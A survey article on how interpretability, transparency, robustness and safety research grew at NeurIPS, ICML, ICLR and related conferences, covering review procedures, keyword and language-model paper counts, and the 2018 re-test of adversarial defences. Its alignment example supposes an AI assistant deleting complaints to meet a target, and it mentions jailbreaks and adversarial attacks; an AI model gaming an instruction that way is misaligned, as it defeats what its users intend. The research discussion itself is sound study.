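# Interpretability, transparency, robustness and safety research at AI conferences since 2018

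## The conferences and the four themes before 2018

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Since about 2018, those conferences have published more and more papers on whether people can understand AI systems, inspect them, rely on them and keep them safe. Most of this work falls under interpretability, transparency, robustness or safety. All four were research topics before 2018, but they were marginal at the conferences, which mostly rewarded better scores on standard tests.

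Three conferences lead the field. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 as a meeting on biological and artificial neural networks and takes place every December; until November 2018 its abbreviation was NIPS. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) meets in summer. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the youngest of the three, meets in spring and grew alongside deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. The AAAI conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is broader and also covers older branches of AI such as planning and logic. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) is sometimes counted as a fifth venue.

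These venues differ in size and in how often their papers are cited. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, collected the main-track long papers of seven conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found 18,701 at NeurIPS, 12,786 at AAAI and 7,691 at ICLR. The average ICLR paper had 230 citations, the average NeurIPS paper 127 and the average AAAI paper 56. A count that pools the venues gives an AAAI paper the same weight as an ICLR paper, although ICLR papers are cited about four times as often on average.

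### How a paper gets into the main track

Machine learning researchers publish their work as conference papers, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. The main track is the set of peer-reviewed papers that a conference accepts for its central programme.

The procedure at NeurIPS is typical. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set the deadline for full papers at 6 May and scheduled decisions for 24 September. Under the main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), a submission has at most nine pages of main text, omits the authors' names and includes a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and research ethics. The organisers can reject a paper that breaks these rules without review. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers about four weeks in June to write their reports. Authors saw the reports on 22 July and had five days to answer. Authors,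 reviewers and an area chair then discussed the paper, after which the reviewers and area chair discussed it without the authors. The area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) told area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program".

The numbers were smaller in 2017, when NIPS received 3,240 submissions and accepted 679, or 21%, according to its *opening remarks* (2017). The 2,093 reviewers wrote 9,747 reviews. Of the accepted papers, 40 were given full talks, 112 short "spotlight" talks and 527 posters. Anonymity seems to have been imperfect, since authors had posted 43% of the submissions online. Of those papers, 29% were accepted, against 15% of the rest. The rate was 35% where reviewers had seen the online version. The programme chairs left the explanation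 open. Authors may post their better work, or a well-known name may help.

Chance also plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs gave a sample of submissions to two separate sets of reviewers, who reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review, so a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. Trends across thousands of papers are more reliable, unless reviewers favor or oppose a whole subject, a bias that new topics have to overcome.

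Workshops, the one-day or two-day meetings attached to a conference, let researchers present work without going through main-track review. NeurIPS received 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026 and accepted 102, judging them on topic, organisers, speakers and logistics (NeurIPS, 2026). Each workshop that takes papers then issues its own call and selects papers itself, usually with lighter review. A new subject can reach a workshop years before the main track because a workshop needs a handful of willing organisers, whereas a main-track paper needs reviewers from across the field to see it as a contribution.

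That judgement has consequences outside the conference. Ranking lists such as CCF and CORE sort venues into tiers, and Ma and colleagues define a top conference as one in the top tiers of those two lists. Research centres also advertise how many papers they have accepted. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announces 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, with 94 in the main track and 16 at workshops. Companies come to hire. In *standard error of what now*, Ben Recht (2025), a machine learning researcher and sharp critic of the conference, mentions its recruiting fair, its parties and signing bonuses based on Google Scholar profiles, the public pages that list a researcher's papers and citations. He gives no figures, and the passage is a polemic.

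Doctoral students have only a few years to publish main-track papers, and they risk failing to do so if they choose a subject that reviewers do not recognise. Once the main track starts accepting papers on a subject, students can choose it with less risk, and their papers add to the next year's programme. Growth in a topic could therefore lead to further growth, though this is an argument from incentives, not a measured effect.

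### The four themes

**Interpretability** is research on how a model arrives at its outputs. For example, a doctor using a program that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays would want to know whether it reacts to the lung or to the label that the hospital prints in the corner of the film. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers found medical classifiers that relied on such labels. An explanation method gives a reason for a single output, for instance by marking the pixels that mattered. This work is also called explainable AI, or XAI. Mechanistic interpretability aims more broadly to identify the internal parts of a network and the computations they carry out.

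**Transparency** means that the makers of a system disclose how they built it, what it is for and how it performs, so that outsiders can inspect it. A firm that buys software to sort job applications might ask whose applications the makers trained it on, and whether it makes more mistakes with applicants over fifty. The makers can answer both questions without knowing how the model works internally.

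**Robustness** means that a system maintains its performance when its inputs differ from the training data or when someone deliberately alters them. For example, a driverless car has to recognise a stop sign that is half covered in snow or that someone has stuck tape on. A sign that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that the model misidentifies it is called an adversarial example.

**Safety** is the broadest of the four terms, and its meaning varies the most. Broadly, it means preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from AI. The narrower sense, used in recent counts and more clearly called "frontier safety", covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, an office manager might tell an AI assistant with access to the company's email to reduce the number of unanswered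 complaints to zero. If the assistant deletes the complaints, it has followed the instruction but not done what the manager intended.

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. If a company publishes a model's full design and test results but nobody can say why it gave a particular answer, the model is transparent but hard to interpret. A spam filter that blocks every message containing "free money" is perfectly interpretable but not robust, because a spammer can defeat it by misspelling one word. A program that writes working computer viruses however the user phrases the request is dangerous because it is robust.

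The four themes also overlap. When a user rewords a forbidden request until a chatbot complies, robustness researchers treat the request as an adversarial input and safety researchers treat it as misuse, but both may write the same paper about it. Some researchers study the insides of models in the hope of detecting dangerous behaviour, so their work belongs to both interpretability and safety. The number of papers counted under each theme therefore depends on how one classifies such work.

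### Accuracy and its critics in 2016 and 2017

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, such as a collection of labelled photographs. The standard empirical paper of the mid-2010s proposed a method, ran it on a few benchmarks and included a table showing that it scored higher than older methods. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) examined the NIPS 2017 papers on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It checked whether each paper contained every step needed to conclude that its algorithm worked, and found that they rarely did; papers often relied on the higher score instead.

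The conference's 2017 slides sort submissions into ten groups, including algorithms, deep learning, applications, optimisation and theory, but none is named after any of the four themes. This is only weak evidence that the themes were neglected, because the 2026 call for papers lists 21 topics and still has no line for interpretability, robustness or safety, years after all three had become ordinary subjects. Titles can mislead too. One of the three best papers of NIPS 2017, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, has the word "safe" in its title but concerns games such as poker, where a safe strategy is one that gives the opponent no new weakness to exploit. Another, by Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi, draws on methods for staying accurate when the data shift, though its title doesn't indicate this.

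Still, a few papers had already described these problems. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the first adversarial examples for deep networks. They started from an image *x* that the network *f* classified correctly, picked a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*. The change was often too small for a person to see, and the network could assign high confidence to the wrong label. A network could therefore score well on a benchmark and still fail on images that looked identical to the test images.

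Early explanation methods date from the same years. One approach computes how strongly the score for a label would respond to a small change in each pixel and displays the result as a heat map. Another, LIME, published in 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that input. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave safety research an agenda by turning a vague worry about future machines into problems that machine learning researchers could work on.

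At NIPS in December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received the test-of-time award, which honours papers of lasting influence, for their 2007 work on random features. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because it produced useful results without an understanding of why they occurred. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals between the layers of a network, which worked very well although researchers could not explain why. Another was the fragility of training, in which a trivial change could alter the result.

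Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, replied within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the word "alchemy" insulting and, worse, wrong. He pointed out that engineers built the telescope before anyone had a theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because they had no guarantee of convergence, although they worked in practice.

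This is a strong argument against waiting for theorems, but Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that rigour meant above all better experiments, of the controlled kind that a physicist runs to find out why something happens. They complained that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks". They also took back part of their evidence, because the failure in one of their examples came from a software bug and not from the training algorithm, Adam. A change in rounding had turned one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to 1, which makes the algorithm divide by zero.

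Rahimi's talk was at most indirectly a plea for interpretability, though it is often remembered as one. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018), a report in the journal *Science*, separates the alchemy problem from the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusion. Researchers might know exactly why their training methods work and still be unable to explain why a model refused someone a loan. The addendum mentions a "complementary groundswell" of work in ethics, fairness, interpretability and safety, and calls that work equally important. So the growth of this work was already visible in 2017, and the same conference hosted a debate on whether interpretability is necessary.

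Criticism of research methods also continued. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, suggested three possible causes of careless papers: the community's rapid expansion, the resulting strain on reviewers, and incentives that rewarded attention and citations over scholarship.

### The growth of the conferences

That expansion is the background to every figure on the four themes. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold rise, or about 26% a year. This slightly overstates the growth, because IJCAI held no conference in 2014 and the first figure covers only four venues. Without IJCAI in either year, the factor would be a little over nine.

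Main-track acceptances at NeurIPS rose from 679 in 2017 to 5,290 in 2025, mostly because submissions rose from 3,240 to 21,575. The acceptance rate rose only from 21% to 24.52%, the latter figure reported in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The mix of topics also changed. *On the spirit of NIPS 2015 and OpenAI* (2015), a conference report from the end of that year, put deep learning at only about 10% of the 2015 papers. Later authors set out to study the opacity and fragility of deep networks.

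A subject with 50 papers at these conferences in 2014 needed about 500 in 2024 to keep the same share of the papers accepted there each year. A tenfold increase in papers on safety or interpretability over that decade would therefore mean that the subject had grown only about as fast as the conferences.

If a theme grew faster than the conferences themselves, the possible reasons include embarrassing failures of existing methods, pressure from outside the field, new rules for authors, money, and the arrival of language models that millions of people use. The research itself may have changed, with main-track papers addressing new questions and needing different evidence, or authors may have used new terms for the kind of paper they were already writing.

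## How much of the published work is about these themes

Whether the four themes grew faster than the conferences depends on which papers one counts. In one search, papers on responsible AI made up about 8% of the main track in 2025, much the same as in 2019. In another count, the share of papers on frontier safety rose 18-fold over the same six years.

### A keyword search of six conferences

The 8% comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey of AI by the Stanford University institute HAI. Its compilers searched the accepted papers of six conferences for keywords related to responsible AI, a broad category that covers privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. Four of the conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) are general, while the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics,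 and Society (AIES) specialise in responsible AI.

The search found 329 papers from 2019 and 1,521 from 2025. In 2025, papers on these themes made up 8.0% of the papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, 7.7% at ICML and 7.6% at ICLR. Stanford HAI describes this proportion as flat since 2019, though at AAAI it fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8.0% in 2025.

The search matched only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES. These figures are a useful test of the keywords because both conferences exist to publish work on the social effects of AI, so nearly every paper they accept ought to qualify. Some of the unmatched papers may fall outside the four subtopics, such as those on working conditions, and Stanford HAI doesn't claim that its subtopics are exhaustive. Still, since the search missed a third of the papers at FAccT, it probably missed many relevant papers at NeurIPS too.

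A paper can fall into several subtopics, so the 1,521 papers of 2025 carry 1,756 labels. The yearly label counts for each subtopic since 2020 are below. The counts for fairness in 2020 and privacy in 2022 come from subtracting the other subtopics' counts from the year's total.

| Subtopic | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 168 | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
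| Fairness and bias | 98 | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 124 | 150 | 92 | 213 | 186 | 248 |

In 2019 security and safety had 162 of the 347 labels. It is the largest area and has added the most papers, but fairness grew faster between 2020 and 2025, 4.7-fold compared with 3.8-fold. Stanford HAI nevertheless calls security and safety the fastest-growing area. Growth was also uneven. Security and safety slipped in 2023, then almost doubled in 2024, as did fairness. Transparency and explainability dropped in 2024 after a steep rise the year before. Some of this movement may come from changes in authors' wording, which a keyword search can't distinguish from changes in what they study.

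### Two counts by language model

Another weakness of keywords is that their meaning depends on context. "Alignment" can refer to the values of an AI system or to lining up two images, and "bias" can be social or statistical. The other two counts therefore use a language model to classify every paper, based on its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning.

In a July 2026 count, the AI model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026. It placed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, in a class for frontier safety and misalignment. There were nine such papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026.

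*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, covers more venues and a slightly shorter period. They classified 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025. They included the four general machine learning conferences and added three on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and the much smaller EAAMO). The machine learning conferences supplied 76.5% of the papers and the ethics venues 2.5%. Silva and Oduro did the count to test their argument that safety research neglects harm to Black people.

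Silva and Oduro classified the papers in two stages. First, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted all the papers into the four classes, with instructions to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second stage could remove papers kept by mistake but not recover those dropped by mistake. This left 8,374 papers, 5,202 in ethics and 3,172 in safety. A related model then reread these papers with longer instructions and rated whether the ethics or safety concern was a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal. It could record disagreement with a paper's class but could not change it. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers rated as side notes, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

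Silva and Oduro's safety class covers frontier safety, which is research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, has a broader scope that also includes malfunctions and risks to society at large. Silva and Oduro chose the narrower scope because AI companies use it when deciding which risks they must act on. Their ethics class covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Their reliability class covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for ordinary or narrow models.

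By these definitions, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% of the total to 6.0%, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. The gap was wider at the machine learning and language conferences, which published 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers that year.

The next table compares the three counts. Stanford HAI gives shares for individual conferences but not for all six together, so the pooled share here is its yearly counts divided by the conference sizes that Silva and Oduro list. The two sources are consistent, since applying the 2025 percentage for each conference to those sizes gives 1,482 papers, within 3% of the 1,521 that the keyword search found.

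| Year | Responsible AI, six conferences | Share | Frontier safety, three conferences | Share | Frontier safety, ten venues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | – | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% | 31 | 0.7% | – | – |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% | 48 | 1.0% | – | – |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
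| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 | – | – | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The ten venues published 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022, or 0.7% of the total. The pooled shares for responsible AI are higher than 8% because they include papers from FAccT and AIES.

### Growth of the conferences and growth in share

The number of papers on a theme in a given year is the number of accepted papers, *N*, times the theme's share, *s*. Growth in the count is therefore growth in *N* multiplied by growth in *s*. For frontier safety at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2025, this gives

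744 / 9 = (12,249 / 2,701) × (6.07% / 0.33%), or roughly 83 = 4.5 × 18.

If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, the three conferences would have published 41 of them in 2025 instead of 744. Responsible AI papers grew 4.6-fold over the same years, about as fast as the conferences themselves. At the ten venues, safety papers increased 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, because the venues grew 2.9-fold and safety's share of papers grew 13-fold. Ethics papers increased 3.8-fold, so their share grew 1.3-fold.

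The large multiples depend on small starting values. If DeepSeek's model missed nine of 18 safety papers in 2019, the share would have grown nine-fold by 2025 instead of 18-fold. Starting from 2020, with 26 papers, also gives about nine-fold. The choice of cut-off matters even more. Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers passing their first screen was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year. This implies that screened safety papers made up 2 to 2.5% of the total in 2020 and about 8% in 2025, a three- to four-fold rise. Among the same papers, the share confirmed at the second stage rose 13-fold.

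The rise in percentage points is much steadier, at 5.7 points for the three conferences from 2019 to 2025 and 5.9 points for the ten venues from 2020 to 2025, with or without the second stage. The best single figure for the growth of frontier safety is therefore about six more papers in every hundred by 2025 than at the start.

Nearly all of that increase came after 2023. The share at the three conferences rose by 1.2 points in the four years to 2023, by 2.6 points in 2024 and by about 2 points in each year since. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which opens on 6 December. ICLR and ICML have already accepted almost as many papers this year as all three conferences did in 2025, including more on safety. The three conferences have had similar shares, so adding NeurIPS may not change the 8.3% much.

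The pooled share of responsible AI papers at the six conferences rose from 9.0% in 2020 to 11.6% in 2023, then fell to 9.5%. The number of these papers grew by 19% from 2024 to 2025, which Stanford HAI presents as consistent growth, but the total number of papers at the six conferences grew by 36%, so responsible AI's share fell. AAAI accounts for most of that drop. Without it, the pooled share would have fallen only from about 10.3% to 9.9%.

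The subtopics also grew at different rates. Between 2020 and 2025, the six conferences grew 2.9-fold. Work on transparency and explainability grew 3.0-fold, about as much as the conferences, although it had been well ahead of them in 2023. Work on privacy only doubled, so its share fell by about a third.

### Why the shares disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "highly capable systems". Under the rules that Silva and Oduro gave their models, an attack on a narrow image classifier is reliability research and an attack on a large language model is safety research. If a researcher switched from altered stop signs to chatbots around 2023, their work would therefore change from reliability to safety research, even though they were still studying how to fool a model by changing its input.

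In 2019 hardly any systems fitted the description, so a definition limited to them could match only a few papers, however much the conferences published on robustness. Part of the rise therefore results from the definition itself. Interpretability is an exception, because work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason counts as safety research even when it uses a toy model. It made up more than half of the 34 safety papers of 2020, but leaving it out hardly changes the trend. The remaining safety papers rose from about 0.2% of the total in 2020 to 4.3% in 2025.

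A keyword search would probably match "robustness" in an abstract whatever kind of model was attacked. If work on language models replaced older work on small models, the keyword share would stay level while the share of papers on frontier safety rose. This is the simplest way to reconcile the two counts.

New work can only have replaced older work if the conferences had published a lot of older work. The best evidence comes from a comparison with Roytburg and Miller (2026). *Mind the Gap!* selected papers by keyword, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each was mainly about safety or ethics. Its broad definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and the formal verification of models. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of those safety papers in their own collection. Only 27% were safety papers under the narrow definition, while 31% were reliability research, 10% ethics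 and 32% general machine learning. The last group included papers that use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, such as work on cautious learning algorithms. The prize-winning 2017 poker paper with "safe" in its title also uses the word in another sense. Of another 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as explainability, 45% were reliability research and 19% were safety papers under the narrow definition.

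So the pool of older work is big enough. But the comparison combines all the years, so it can't show that the pool shrank as frontier safety grew. Yearly totals for the reliability class would settle this, but the main results of both language-model counts include such totals for safety and not for reliability.

The combined share of papers on safety, ethics and reliability probably rose between 2020 and 2025, and the keyword search probably missed part of the rise. Safety and ethics together grew from 5.1% of the ten venues' papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. For the combined share to have stayed flat, reliability would have had to fall by 7.3 percentage points. It would also have had to start above 7.3%, since such work has not disappeared. ICML still accepted papers on uncertainty and on the robustness of image detectors in 2026. This is possible, but it would have required a very steep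 decline in a line of research that reviewers had already accepted.

The keyword figures support this. In 2020 the search matched 9.0% of papers at its six conferences, while Silva and Oduro's models classified 5.1% of the papers they covered as safety or ethics. The higher keyword figure would be expected if the search was matching older work on small models. By 2025 the search matched 9.5%, compared with 12.4% in those two classes, although the keywords are supposed to cover explainability and security as well. The comparison is weakened by the difference in venues, but the keywords also seem to miss papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone. There the keyword search found about 960 responsible AI papers in 2025, and the language model found 744 on frontier safety. If the keywords matched all 744, only about 215 papers would remain for fairness, privacy, and all the explanation and robustness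 research on smaller models. Ethics alone should account for about 500 if it was as common at these three conferences as at the machine learning and language conferences together.

Unless the language models include far too many papers, the keyword search must therefore miss hundreds, probably ones that use newer terms. "Jailbreak", for a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, is one of the most common words for harm in safety abstracts, but few authors used it in this sense before chatbots. The keyword share thus stayed level partly because work on language-model safety replaced some of the older work on robustness and explanation, and partly because the search missed some of the newer work.

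Authors also disagree about which papers count as safety research. ICML asks them to file each submission under a subject area, and safety is now one of the options. For the 2026 conference, a paper on detecting AI-generated images was filed under safety. A paper on training language models on conflicting human preferences listed "AI safety" as a keyword but was filed under large language models. Under the frontier definition, the preference paper seems to fit safety better than the detection paper does.

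### How far the labels can be trusted

To check their labels, Silva and Oduro ran a model from another company, Google's Gemma 4, on samples of the same papers with the same instructions. For the first stage, they drew 100 papers from each of the four classes and weighted the results to match the full collection. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper in 98% of cases.

That figure is high partly because almost 88% of all papers are ones to drop, and two careless readers would agree on most of those by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The screen has a kappa of 0.89, which is very good. Even so, disagreement on 2% of the collection amounts to nearly 1,400 papers, which is substantial compared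 with the 8,374 that the screen kept.

The second stage was less reliable. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but they would agree about 72% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.46. Gwet's AC1, which works better when one answer dominates, is 0.79. Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label. Using it also turns a three- or four-fold rise in share into a 13-fold rise, which is another reason to prefer percentage points.

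One of the two authors then reviewed all 131 labels on which the models differed and agreed with the DeepSeek models on 96 (73%). The share was higher for the second stage (29 of 34) and lower for the first-stage screen (12 of 30). In all 18 cases where the DeepSeek screen was wrong, it had kept a paper the author would have dropped, such as one about statistical bias or one about game theory that mentioned fairness only as a motive. The screen therefore errs toward including too much, as instructed, and the second stage removes many of the mistakes.

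This check covers only papers on which the models disagreed, so it misses any that both models misclassified in the same way. One person made all the judgements, and nobody knows how often a second person would agree. The models were also given only titles and abstracts, where authors present their work in the best light. If mentioning safety there has become an advantage, some of the growth comes from papers that added a mention of safety without changing the research, and neither Gemma nor a person reading the abstract would detect this.

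The team behind the three-conference count has put the model's reasoning for every paper online, where readers can dispute individual labels. The team concedes that the boundary between frontier safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy, and its summary of results doesn't compare the model's labels with human judgement. Its figure of 6.1% for 2025 is close to Silva and Oduro's 6.4%, which may seem reassuring, especially since one group wants to help safety research and the other wants to criticise it.

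The two counts are far from independent, though. Both rely on DeepSeek's Flash models, and their four classes have almost the same names. They also cover many of the same papers, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of the ten-venue collection. The close match means the method gives the same answer when repeated, but a mistake in the shared definition would appear in both counts.

Gemma is a better test of the choice of model, and would have kept 12.5% of the papers in the first stage, compared with DeepSeek's 12.1%. Roytburg and Miller are a better test of the definition, because they wrote their own. Silva and Oduro's models also put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in the ethics class, but the two classifications disagree on safety, as the 27% above shows. Both classifications put 97% of the matched papers at FAccT in either ethics or safety, compared with 37% at NeurIPS.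 Classifiers therefore agree on what AI ethics is, and their disagreement about safety is greatest at the conferences where researchers publish most of the safety work.

The labels are less reliable for narrower categories. The three-conference count has 55 papers on testing models for dangerous capabilities, while the ten-venue count has 11. For adversarial robustness, the numbers are 298 and 127. The three-conference count includes papers from 2026, which explains some of the gap, but the ten-venue count is lower in both categories despite covering seven more venues. The yearly totals are reliable enough to show that frontier safety research rose steeply after 2023, but small differences between subfields could easily come from the wording of the labeling instructions.

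### Counts of earlier work

All three counts start in 2019 or 2020. Earlier bibliometric studies go further back, but they cover the research literature as a whole rather than the main tracks of a fixed set of conferences.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* is a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It covers robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. CSET used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citations. This has an advantage over keywords because it can put papers on the same problem together even if they use different words for it. The result still depends on which areas are chosen, and CSET notes that its three don't make up the whole of AI safety.

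The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the same centre, trained a classifier instead. According to ETO's *how we define ai safety tools*, its staff wrote simple rules for recognising safety papers, based mostly on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time on a test set. They used these rules to label a large body of papers roughly, trained the classifier on those labels, and ran it on English-language AI articles from a broad academic database. The rules also drew on a paper's year of publication. If the classifier learned from this that recent papers are more likely to be about safety, part of the growth it measured would come from its makers' assumption.

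In *AI Safety: State of the Field Through Quantitative Lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found a marked increase in research activity from 2015. That fits the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and the groundswell that Rahimi and Recht noticed in 2017. But very little of this activity can have reached the main tracks of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, since the language model identified only nine frontier safety papers among the 2,701 they accepted in 2019.

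## Robustness research and the failed defences of 2018

Robustness fitted into the main track more easily than the other three themes because researchers could report it as a percentage on a benchmark, like other results. In 2018, a re-test of nine new defences showed that most of the published percentages were far too high.

### A change of 8 in 255

The standard test images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes such as ship, horse and truck. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually allow an attacker to change each number by at most 8. They write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the range, and most people would not notice the change.

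Such small changes can add up. Suppose a simple classifier gives a photograph of a ship 10 more points for "ship" than for "airplane", and changing any one of the photograph's 3,072 numbers by 1 moves this lead by 0.001 points. Changing a single number by 8 moves the lead by only 0.008 points. But if an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers by 8, each in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead falls by 24.6 points and the classifier answers "airplane". Random noise of the same size would typically move the lead by only about 0.4 points, because most of the changes would cancel out.

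Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks, although they do more than add up their inputs like this, behave linearly enough for small changes to accumulate in much the same way. An attacker with a copy of the network can find the harmful direction from the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each input number affects the network's error.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, so researchers attack the model and count the images it still gets right. The result is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it, and a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust.

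### Adversarial training

The most durable defence came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which ICLR accepted for its 2018 conference. They described training as a contest between an attacker and a trainer:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

- *θ* stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
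- *x* is an image and *y* its correct label.
- *δ* is the change that the attacker adds to the image.
- *S* is the set of allowed changes, here all those that move no colour value by more than 8/255.
- *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is.
- E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data.

For each image, the attacker chooses the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The trainer then looks for the parameters that minimize the average of these losses. Without the "max", the formula describes ordinary training.

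Finding the exact worst change is not feasible for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This method takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any value that goes over the limit. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2. They then trained the network on the altered images with the correct labels.

The defence is only as good as this search. To test the search, the team ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses were always similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiments don't prove this, and the team acknowledged that isolated, much worse cases might exist.

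With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against 20 steps, which shows how much robust accuracy depends on the attack. They called the result "still far from satisfactory", published their code and invited other researchers to attack the networks.

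### The re-test of nine defences

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes ICLR 2018 as "teeming with defense methods". In February 2018, before the conference met, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported re-testing nine of its accepted papers, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They chose papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but excluded two that offered mathematical proofs. ICML gave their study a best paper award that summer.

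Seven of the nine defences relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients. They deprived the attacker of a usable gradient, so the usual search for images that fool the network failed, even though such images still existed. Some converted the image into a form that has no gradient. Some altered the image or the network at random on each run, so the gradient from one run was unreliable for the next. Others put the image through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large.

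Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable direction by approximating the missing gradients, averaging over the randomness or restating the search problem. Their attacks kept to the limits each paper had set for its attacker, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. The table gives results for four of the defences, one of them in two versions.

| Defence | Images | Robust accuracy in the original paper | After the re-test |
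|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards one that a generative model rates as likely) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations (for example, rebuild the image from patches of clean images) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
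| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

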